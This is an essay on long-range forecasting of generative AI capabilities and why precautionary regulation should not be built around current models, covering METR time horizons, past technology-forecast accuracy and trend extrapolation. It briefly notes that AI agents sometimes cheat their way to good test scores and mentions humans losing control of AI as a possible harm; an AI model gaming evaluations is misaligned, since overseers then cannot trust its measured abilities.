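# Forecasting Generative AI over Twenty Years, and Why Precautionary Policy Should Not Assume Current Models

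## What a twenty-year AI forecast covers, and the argument about current models

Generative AI refers to AI systems that produce text, images, code, sound or actions. Most of them run on large models, which developers train on broad collections of data instead of programming them for one job. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The European Union's AI Act uses that term, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. The report had expert advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations.

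Governments are writing rules for generative AI now, and those rules will stay in force for years. How far should a rule meant to prevent serious harm depend on what AI can do when the rule is drafted? A twenty-year forecast made in December 2026 concerns the world of 2046, and lawmaking is slow enough to make that date relevant. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act takes full effect on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. A law that takes seven years from proposal to full effect, and then stays in force for another thirteen, has to suit AI as it changes over twenty years.

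### What a forecast claims

A forecast is a claim about the future that later events can show to be right or wrong. It needs a date, and a careful one also gives probabilities. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, forecast where METR's main measure, the task time horizon, would be at the end of the year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds with a given reliability, usually half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take an expert five hours, though the model itself may take a different amount of time. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the forecast's median as 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

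The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns. Cotra's was just under a year. (The two horizons have nothing to do with each other beyond the word.)

A scenario describes one possible future, not necessarily the most likely one, and is useful for testing plans. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to treat AI forecasts as scenarios. They recommend that governments plan for AI the way defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on its probability.

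The meaning of a forecast also depends on whether it covers capability, deployment or social effect. Capability is what a system can do when someone competent uses it, deployment is how widely people use it, and social effect is the resulting change in productivity, jobs or security. These can arrive decades apart or almost together. Productivity across American manufacturing took two to four decades to rise after the sector first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work until 2045 may therefore both be right. For rules against serious harm, capability tends to matter first, because a dangerous ability can do damage before many people have access to it.

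Capability is hard to measure, so forecasters often begin with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It equals the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds of training. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute is convenient for regulators but a crude guide to capability, since two models trained with the same amount can differ a good deal in what they can do.

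### The AI of 2006 and of 2026

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference to mark fifty years since the summer workshop that launched the field of AI. Its aims included assessing how far AI had come and projecting where it was going (Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* (The Dartmouth, 2006) reported that Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 workshop, expected "a lot of progress in the next few years". AI programs in 2006 were each built for a particular job. The chess program Deep Fritz, which beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, that December, could only play chess. No program could beat a professional at the board game Go in an even game on a full-sized board.

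Twenty years later, a single general-purpose system writes software, answers expert-level science questions and works as an agent, taking a long series of actions without a person directing each one. In March 2025, METR introduced its time horizon measure and put the longest horizon at about 50 minutes (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). A year later, its estimate for a new model was about 12 hours, as Cotra reports. In November, METR's testers found that the abilities most useful for AI research were still improving fast and had become harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The models are weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains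 Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

A lawmaker who accurately described AI in 2006 would have described narrow programs, each with a known purpose. A rule based on that description would not have clearly covered a system whose users choose its purpose.

### The argument in five steps

The case against fitting precautionary rules to present models runs as follows.

1. Rules outlast the models that their drafters had in view. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four leading laboratories each released a major new model. Legislation works on a scale of years, and the AI Act's own chapter on general-purpose models was missing from the 2021 proposal.

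2. Nobody can closely predict capabilities over the life of a rule. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically, and 2030 is only four years away.

3. Some of the possible harms are serious or irreversible. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A manufacturer can recall a faulty car. Nobody can recall a pathogen, or the files of a model that thousands of people have already copied.

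4. Lawmakers can design rules that do not depend on a close forecast. One device is a trigger: an observable condition, fixed in advance, that brings a duty or a review into effect. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, whenever that turns out to be.

5. So precautionary policy should not build in the limits of current models.

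Cotra's forecast shows how uncertain the subject of step 2 is, even over a few months. By early March, Cotra thought the January numbers for software were "much too conservative", because a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for the leading model in January. The 95% confidence interval for the new estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. Since testers could only place an existing model within a twelvefold range, a narrow estimate for 2046 deserves little trust.

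The fifth step follows from the first four only with an added principle about how to act when the danger is uncertain. The usual candidate is the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm. The conclusion applies only to rules meant to prevent serious harm, so a school curriculum or a research subsidy can still be based on this year's models. It also does not imply that AI will become far more powerful. A rule that makes sense only if progress is fast also depends on a forecast, and Sarma and colleagues still consider another "AI winter", a long stall in research, plausible.

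### Five ways to assume current models

The phrase "assuming current models" covers several different mistakes, and a drafter who avoids one can easily make another.

The plainest way for a policy to assume current models is to assume their present abilities. A rule that a person must approve each piece of work an AI agent completes, for example, is reasonable while the pieces are small. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. METR's estimate of about 12 hours is for tasks that agents complete half the time, so the two numbers don't show a trend. But a reviewer who receives a day and a half's worth of code at once has a different job from the one the rule's drafters pictured.

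Policymakers can easily assume, without noticing, that the failings of current models will last. Newsroom America reports that the newest models are now rated "borderline above the bar" at designing good tests of AI, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Yet METR's results make this look like a task that a rule could safely leave to humans. The same assumption can also make a rule too strict. If regulators banned a medical use because today's models invent facts, the ban would block a later model that does not.

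A third assumption is that a model's capability comes from its training run. Legal thresholds based on training compute rely on this, but recent gains have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. One such technique is to let a model use more computing power while it works out an answer, and that computing power does not count toward the training total.

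Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, but watching the big spenders will be enough for regulators only while dangerous capabilities stay expensive. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result, which lets later developers reach the same capability for less money. Sarma and colleagues note that an influential 2020 forecast underestimated how quickly this reduction would happen.

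The last assumption is about who can make the models, which depends partly on cost. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks, most of them voluntary, for managing the risks of their most advanced AI. Regulating AI through a dozen known companies depends on the makers remaining few, easy to identify and within reach of a court. It may also depend on the makers being people, and OpenAI said that a model it released in February 2026 was instrumental in creating itself.

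### Which step each objection attacks

Critics can object to step 1 that lawmakers can and do change rules. The EU published a regulation amending the AI Act on 24 July 2026, two years after the Act itself, and it entered into force three days later. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists longer deadlines for high-risk systems and new prohibited practices among the changes. If amending rules is that practical, a legislature could write rules for current models and revise them as needed.

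Models may also be changing more slowly than the tests suggest, which would weaken step 1. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths estimated from METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. Naam writes about forecasting, not law, but the comparison is relevant to both. If AI improves more slowly in real work than on benchmarks, a rule written for today's models stays suitable for longer.

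Step 2 faces two objections. First, some inputs to AI are fairly predictable, and a critic could argue that this is enough to write rules around. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as robust signals, though they give specific dates a low rating. Second, some leaders of AI laboratories expect systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level within one to four years. On that view, twenty years is the wrong span because the institutions that the rules depend on may not keep up with events.

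Critics of step 3 dispute what counts as a possible harm. The use of AI to commit fraud and make non-consensual intimate images is well documented. Other dangers, such as humans losing control of AI systems, are much less certain, and a sceptic will want a probability, or at least a detailed explanation of how they could happen, before letting them shape the law.

A practical objection to step 4 is that a rule general enough to fit unknown models may be too vague to obey or enforce. Europe has had trouble even with the models it knows. According to the European Parliament timeline, its standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk systems, and had published one by October 2026. Sarma and colleagues do expect some measures to hold up even under "a paradigm fundamentally different from current approaches", but these measures build government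 capacity, such as expert staff, testing and international forums. Their durability does not establish that a binding duty on developers can be equally durable.

Finally, someone can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth, because guarding against systems that do not exist has drawbacks. Compliance may favour large companies over start-ups, barriers to open-source development may concentrate power in a few laboratories, and nobody can count the research that people never pursued. An appeal to catastrophe can also justify almost any amount of precaution if nothing limits it. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Critics of step 5 would base rules on evidence about existing systems and accept some delay as a result.

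## How accurate twenty-year technology forecasts have been

Past technology forecasts provide a test of the claim that nobody can closely predict AI over the life of a rule. Forecasters have published predictions twenty and thirty years ahead since at least the 1960s, and enough of the predicted dates have passed for researchers to score them. The accuracy scores range from 14% to 89%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the researchers scored the forecasts.

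### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a military strategist turned forecaster, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel assess the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* According to Luke Muehlhauser (2017) of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, eight judges from industry and universities independently rated each item on a five-point scale. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 something that might still happen, 4 a plain mistake, and 5 a prediction that left the judge wondering what the forecasters had been thinking. An item passed if its average rating was 2 or lower.

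The judges rated about 45 of the hundred forecasts as correct. When Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, while every other field was below about 50%. The judges gave some of their highest ratings to the forecasts of pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to the home. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were near the bottom. The futurist Andy Hines later assessed the same list alone and found that 49% of the forecasts had clearly happened by the turn of the century and another 25% were close. Counting those as correct would raise his figure to 74%.

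Kahn and Wiener were right about half the time over 33 years, but they had expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that these innovations were highly likely. Because that sentence is ambiguous, Muehlhauser checks it against the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described those as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If each of the hundred innovations was likelier than that, Kahn and Wiener must have given each one a probability above 83%, and fewer than half came true.

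### Experts on future breakthroughs, 1964

Three years before Kahn and Wiener's book, RAND tried a more organised way of asking experts. Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) used the Delphi technique, in which experts fill in questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and of the dissenters' reasons, and answer again. The experts don't meet, so persuasive or famous members have less influence. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. They divided them into six panels, on subjects such as automation, space and weapons, and put four rounds of questions to each.

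Gordon and Helmer asked the panel on scientific breakthroughs to list inventions that seemed both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, then reduced the answers to 49 items. Each expert gave the probability that an item would arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these to work out the year by which each expert thought the item had a 50% chance of arriving, and took the median across the panel. The median was 1986 for controlled fusion power and 1990 for substantial control over regional weather. The automation panel also chose 1990 for a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150, and none of the three developments had happened by its predicted date.

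Repeating the questions typically narrowed the range covering the middle half of the experts' answers to about five-eighths of its original width, though some of that may have come from better wording. In the third round, the middle half of answers about the IQ-test machine ran from 1985 to 2025. Gordon and Helmer then added a note that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to printed questions. In the fourth round, the range narrowed to 1984 to 2000 and the median moved from 1995 to 1990, which proved wrong.

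Gordon and Helmer also measured how much more the panel disagreed about events it expected further in the future. For an event that the panel expected *x* years ahead, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about ⅔*x* to 1⅔*x* years ahead, which is 13 to 33 years for an event expected in twenty. If the same pattern held today and a panel's median date was 2046, the middle half of its answers would fall between 2039 and 2059, and a quarter of its members would expect the event later still, or never. These figures cover only events that somebody on the panel had thought of. Gordon and Helmer wrote that they could not hope to uncover "unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs" with their study.

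Decades later, RAND looked back on the exercise. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) reported that many of the predictions had come true, and gave automatic language translators as one example. Such translators do exist now, but Gordon and Helmer's summary of the panels' answers forecast that translating machines would be helping worldwide communication by 1984.

### One marking rule for sixteen documents

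The success rate is much lower when forecasts are held to their dates. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 61 forecasts from the RAND study this way and counted 11 successes. The 61 forecasts were part of a larger sample that Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, compiled for Open Philanthropy. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from sixteen documents dating from 1964 to 2000, including *The Year 2000* and reports from the United Nations and NASA. Open Philanthropy had chosen the documents partly for their analytical rigour. The forecasts looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from technology to population, and the team could establish what had happened for 435 of them.

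Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. A prediction made in 2026 for 2046 would succeed if the event came at any time from 2040 to 2052. Where forecasters had given a range of dates, Mullins used that range. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, and economic forecasts did worst, at under 20%.

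The success rate also varied with the way the forecasters had worked. Leaving out two methods with eight or fewer forecasts each, Mullins found:

| Forecasting method | Successes | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Reasoning about a trend without numbers | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 40 | 133 | 30% |
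| Asking experts | 10 | 61 | 16% |

The table can't show whether the expert forecasts in the bottom row did worse because of their method or because their subject was harder. Nearly all of them came from the 1964 RAND study, whose panels were trying to imagine breakthroughs, while half of the forecasts in the top row came from a United Nations study of urban and rural population growth.

Mullins estimated that a random guess would have succeeded 21% of the time. The expert panels scored slightly below that rate, though not by enough to rule out chance, so these figures give no reason to think that they beat guessing. Mullins concluded that every method did, but the statistical test could only show that a method was worse than guessing.

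More surprisingly, the success rate was about the same at every time horizon, at 34% for ten years, 33% for eleven to twenty, and 36% beyond twenty. The rule partly explains this because it permits larger errors at longer horizons, so a forecast that is off by five years fails at a ten-year horizon but succeeds at a twenty-year one. However, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study that Mullins worked on, used the same 30% rule and found that the time horizon significantly influenced accuracy. Of the nine forecast attributes it tested, the only other one with a significant influence was the forecasting method.

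### How military forecasts scored 76%

The most encouraging result comes from a US Army Research Laboratory study in which forecasts from the 1990s scored an average of 0.76 out of 1 for accuracy. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti collected descriptions of future warfare, most of them set in 2020, from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book of analysis, an Army project and a novel. They drew 81 statements from these sources, such as that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 to 1, with partial credit for forecasts that were partly right. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing score, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

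Other ways of scoring the same 81 statements give different results. Sixty-six statements, or 81%, got at least half marks, and 59, or 73%, got more than half. Kott and Perconti also counted 72 statements, or 89%, that pointed to lines of research which had advanced and were still active, a measure that can count a forecast as correct even if nobody has built the technology it predicted.

All of these are far above the 14% that, according to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues found for technology forecasts eleven or more years ahead. Fye and colleagues' figure for shorter horizons was 38–39%. Differences in the scoring rules help explain the gap. Kott and Perconti gave full marks if, by 2020, a system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use. Early arrival did not lower the score. If a forecaster writing in 1996 expected a weapon in 2020 and it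 appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would score the forecast as entirely true, but it would fail under the 30% rule because the window opens in 2013.

Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to score and removed the forecasters' caveats. A statement that a technology might be available if research went well became a prediction that it would be available. This may have been unfair to careful forecasters whose technology never arrived, but it also gave full credit for hedged predictions that came true. Some of the predictions were easy to get right, such as the one that computers would be widely used on the battlefield.

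The score omits technologies that arrived without anyone in the sample predicting them. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps a far more profound limitation than the difficulties of scoring forecasts, and say that failing to foresee a technology is just as serious as wrongly predicting one. In an invented example, forecasters name ten technologies and eight of them arrive, but so do twelve other important ones that nobody named. The forecasters were right 80% of the time, but a government that relied on them had warning of only 8 of the 20 technologies that arrived, or 40%. Albright and Mullins, like Kott and Perconti, report only the share of predictions that came true.

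### One forecast and two fair judges

Gordon and Helmer's picture of the year 2000 included general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases. Did it come true?

One judge takes the forecast to mean that people would be able to get vaccines against a range of bacteria and viruses, and marks it right because they could in 2000. A second judge takes "general" to mean one treatment that protects against infections of all kinds, which nobody had in 2000, and marks the forecast wrong. The second judge has a good argument, since experts asked in 1964 about breakthroughs would hardly have named something that doctors already had. Mullins's team suspected that they were misreading the forecast for the same reason, because vaccines against individual diseases had been available since the early 1900s.

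The two judges could agree on the first reading and still disagree about whether the forecast was right. If it describes the state of the world in 2000, it was right. If it gives the date when something would first happen, it was wrong, because the 30% rule allows about eleven years on either side of 2000 and vaccines came several decades too early.

Even when a forecast is precisely worded, people can disagree about whether it was accurate. In 1978 a forecaster predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990, and the true figure was 58.5%. Many people would call that a near miss, but Mullins recorded it as a failure because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985, which was too early for a twelve-year forecast.

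### Why the scores are hard to interpret

That example comes from a footnote in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, in which Muehlhauser explains why he had learned so little from the record of past forecasts. The first reason he lists is vague wording. Another is that forecasters seldom said how confident they were. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is perfectly calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Kahn and Wiener, unusually, left enough clues for readers to work out roughly how confident they were.

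Most of the studies also lack a baseline, the score someone could have got with little effort or knowledge. Nobody in the 1990s asked a sample of educated people which of the 81 military statements they expected to come true, so we can't tell how much of the 0.76 took skill. Kott and Perconti mention one study that does allow a rough baseline. In 1981, its forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011 they had been right about 13, or 72%. Tossing a coin for each would give nine correct predictions on average, and 13 or more about one time in twenty. The forecasters therefore probably knew something, but the evidence for this is weaker than 72% might suggest. Muehlhauser does not accept Mullins's 21% as a baseline, partly because some of the forecasts were not about dates. One was that fusion would *not*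 be a significant source of energy in 2000.

Selection also affects the scores. Forecasters choose what to forecast, and can raise their scores by choosing things that are easy to predict. Researchers then choose which documents to score, and exclude forecasts they cannot verify. Mullins's team could not verify 326 (43%) of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess, and these may have been more or less accurate than the rest.

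One large study avoids most of these problems, but it covers politics and economics, and its published results stop well short of twenty years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to put probabilities on fixed sets of outcomes, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. According to the scores Open Philanthropy gives from Tetlock's 2005 book, the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points over one or two years, and about 16 points over longer periods, mostly three to five years. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from roughly 16% to 13%. Accuracy declined less than people often suppose, but the results don't show whether the decline stays this small over twenty years.

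### Why computing did better

Two sets of judges, assessing forecasts made about thirty years apart, found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others. Albright's panel rated forecasts about computers and communication far above those in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's study, statements about information technologies, such as sensors and networks, received an average score of 0.87. Statements about physical technologies, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65, and a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

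Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing's capabilities had been rising and its costs falling for long enough that forecasters could see both trends, which then continued. Kott and Perconti are more cautious and call the reasons "far from obvious". The computing forecasts may also have been easier. Business use of computers can become pervasive in many ways, whereas putting a person into hibernation for months requires solving one particular, very difficult problem. Neither study matched its forecasts for difficulty, so both explanations may be partly right.

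If Albright is right, the forecasts with a good record are those that predicted something already improving would keep improving, such as computers becoming cheaper and more numerous. Forecasts of new abilities, such as what computers would be able to understand, did badly. In 1964, RAND's automation panel predicted a machine that could pass IQ tests in 1990, but no such machine appeared that year.

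Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, argues that new kinds of system keep long trends going rather than spoiling forecasts. The computation that $1,000 buys rose fairly smoothly through the twentieth century as engineers moved from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes and then to transistors. When each technology levelled off, another took over. Kott finds a similar regularity in weapons from the longbow to the tank, using a measure based on the energy a weapon can direct at its target.

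This argument is good for forecasting what computation will cost in 2046, but much less useful for forecasting what people will do with it, because the cost curve looks the same whether the machines are running payrolls or writing software. Kott's weapons curve also changed pace, with the measure doubling about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. A forecaster in 1820 who extrapolated from five centuries of data would have badly underestimated the measure's value in 1900.

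### What a policymaker can infer

The record suggests treating the parts of a long-range forecast differently, and it does not support ignoring such forecasts altogether. If a forecast for 2046 extends something that people have measured for decades, the best available precedent is a success rate of about one in two, counting forecasts that were up to six years early or late. If it names a new ability that experts believe is coming, the rate is nearer one in six, though that figure rests almost entirely on one study from 1964. In both cases the stated confidence needs a heavy discount, given how a hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener apparently thought at least 83% likely turned out.

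For a rule against serious harm, the technologies a forecast omits are a larger problem than the ones it gets wrong. A regulator can allow for a wrong date by widening the range, and loses little by preparing for a technology that never comes. But the regulator can't correct in this way for a technology the forecast omits, and none of these studies measured how often forecasts left one out. So even an excellent forecasting score is a poor reason to write a rule that covers only the systems the forecaster named.

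## Extending present trends, and how quickly the error grows

Forecasts that extended a measured trend had the best record in Mullins's sample, and AI researchers have several trends to extend. Trend extrapolation means measuring something for a few years, fitting a curve to the measurements and continuing the curve. It assumes that whatever drove the change will keep driving it in the same way, which is often reasonable over a year or two. Over twenty years, though, a small error in the estimated rate leads to a very large error in the result.

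### What a scaling law predicts

Some of the smoothest trends in AI concern how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Loss measures the model's prediction error as the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

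A scaling law describes how loss falls as training compute rises:

loss = floor + a × compute^(−b)

The floor is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Developers estimate the floor and the constants *a* and *b* by fitting the curve to small training runs, then use it to predict the loss of a much larger run before they pay for it. If *b* is 0.15, ten times the compute removes about 29% of the gap between the loss and the floor, and each halving of the gap requires about a hundred times the compute.

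In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But Kaplan also points out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at tasks such as writing code. This stage can matter a great deal. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

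Loss would be a poor guide to particular abilities even without a second stage, because it is an average over all the test text. Very few tokens in that text depend on knowing how to break into a computer network. A model could become much better at predicting those tokens while its average loss hardly changed, so a regulator worried about cyberattacks would learn little from the loss curve.

### How METR measures the task time horizon

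The task time horizon is an attempt to measure abilities directly. To produce it, METR first hires people skilled in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. METR then runs an AI agent on each task six times, checks for runs in which the agent cheated its way to a good score, and fits a curve that has this form:

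probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *k* sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. *H* is the time horizon, the task length at which the probability of success is one half. The curve smooths over large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

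In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's 2025 data had shown it doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The horizon grows tenfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier one.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) puts the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The November figure is about 110 days. Fitting the whole record gives a slower trend than fitting only the latest part, so a forecaster has to decide which part of the past the future will resemble.

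The trend also depends somewhat on the mix of tasks, as METR (2026) found when it updated its test suite in January. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's strongest testers took on its hardest tasks, a possible bias that remained untested.

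Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI capability has this problem. No measure has a unit that always represents the same amount of capability, as a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of extra heat, so a steady line on a chart may not represent steady progress.

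Finally, unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

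### From 27 hours to the age of the universe

If the horizon is 27 hours now and keeps doubling every *d* months, it will be 27 × 2^(m/d) hours after *m* months. The table converts the results into working time, at 40 hours a week and 2,000 hours a year.

| Time after November 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Faster result divided by slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 weeks | 7 weeks | 3 |
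| 3 years | 6 months | 14 years | 29 |
| 10 years | 2,000 years | 146 million years | 75,000 |
| 20 years | 280 million years | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ years | 5.6 billion |

Both columns start from the same measurement and use doubling times from METR. After one year the projections differ by a factor of three, which a planner could tolerate. After three years they differ by a factor of about 30. After twenty years they differ by a factor of more than five billion, and the faster trend gives a task length more than a hundred million times the age of the universe.

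A mistake about the starting point is much less harmful than a mistake about the rate. If the 27-hour estimate of today's horizon is 2.3 times too high, every later figure is too high by the same factor, and the 3.6-month trend reaches each level about four months later than forecast. But an error in the doubling time compounds. If the true doubling time is 3.96 months instead of 3.6, a 10% difference and the largest consistent with ErnestScribbler's checks, the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.9 after three years and 67 after twenty.

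Naam objects that estimates based on METR's measure run 33 times higher than the horizon OpenAI found in its own work. If that ratio stays fixed, the horizon on real work is five doublings behind the benchmark, or about a year and a half at the faster pace. That lag would matter little for a law meant to last twenty years. However, Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest. If the real doubling time is longer, the gap will keep widening, but four months of data from one company are weak evidence that it is.

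The measure stops being meaningful long before 2046, because the projected tasks become too long for any person to do. METR counts something as a single task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. The longest task one person could do is therefore a career's work, about 80,000 hours. The horizon passes that length in spring 2030 on the 3.6-month trend and in summer 2033 on the seven-month trend.

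Testers would run into difficulty sooner. On the slower trend, by late 2029 METR would need tasks that take a person about 950 hours. Timing two people on each of fifty such tasks would take 95,000 hours, or nearly fifty years of full-time work for one person.

### What could slow the trend

Exponential trends usually slow eventually, and METR has checked whether this one is slowing. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, it found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and becomes infinite at a definite date. METR also decided against an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and later flattens, because the data showed no slowing. But data from before a slowdown can't show when it will come. METR notes that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data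 give wildly different estimates of the level at which the curve flattens.

Small, steady changes in the doubling time have a large effect over twenty years. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% longer than the last, twenty years allows about 21 doublings instead of 67, and the horizon reaches about 37,000 years of work. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within three years. Neither end point is a serious prediction, but the two curves are nearly identical at first. Three doublings take 10.8 months at a constant pace, 11.9 if progress is slowing and 9.8 if it is speeding up. METR's measurements are too noisy to detect a difference of a month. In January, the top of its confidence interval for one leading model was 2.3 times the central estimate,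 a gap equal to more than four months of progress at the current pace.

Cost could slow the trend. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and that figure triples every year, it reaches $59 trillion after ten years, roughly half of what the world economy now produces annually. Investors will stop well before that unless AI has made the economy much larger. Electricity supply sets a similar limit. If the largest data centre uses one gigawatt and that doubles every year, then within twelve years a single site would need more electricity than the whole world now generates. These growth rates are illustrative, but any constant percentage growth eventually reaches such a limit, and slower growth reaches it later.

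The supply of data is harder to assess. People have written a finite amount of text, and a good deal of it is not worth training on. But models can also generate practice problems and attempt to solve them, and reinforcement learning uses these problems and attempts as training material. This works best where a computer can check the answer, so a shortage of human-written text might slow progress much more in fields such as legal judgement than in programming. More efficient algorithms can postpone all three limits by getting more from the same money, power or data.

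A government also can't rely on slower growth in compute to limit capability, because developers could go on improving models without using more compute. Even if spending stopped rising, a rule based on the abilities of the last model before the stop could become outdated.

### AI that speeds up AI research

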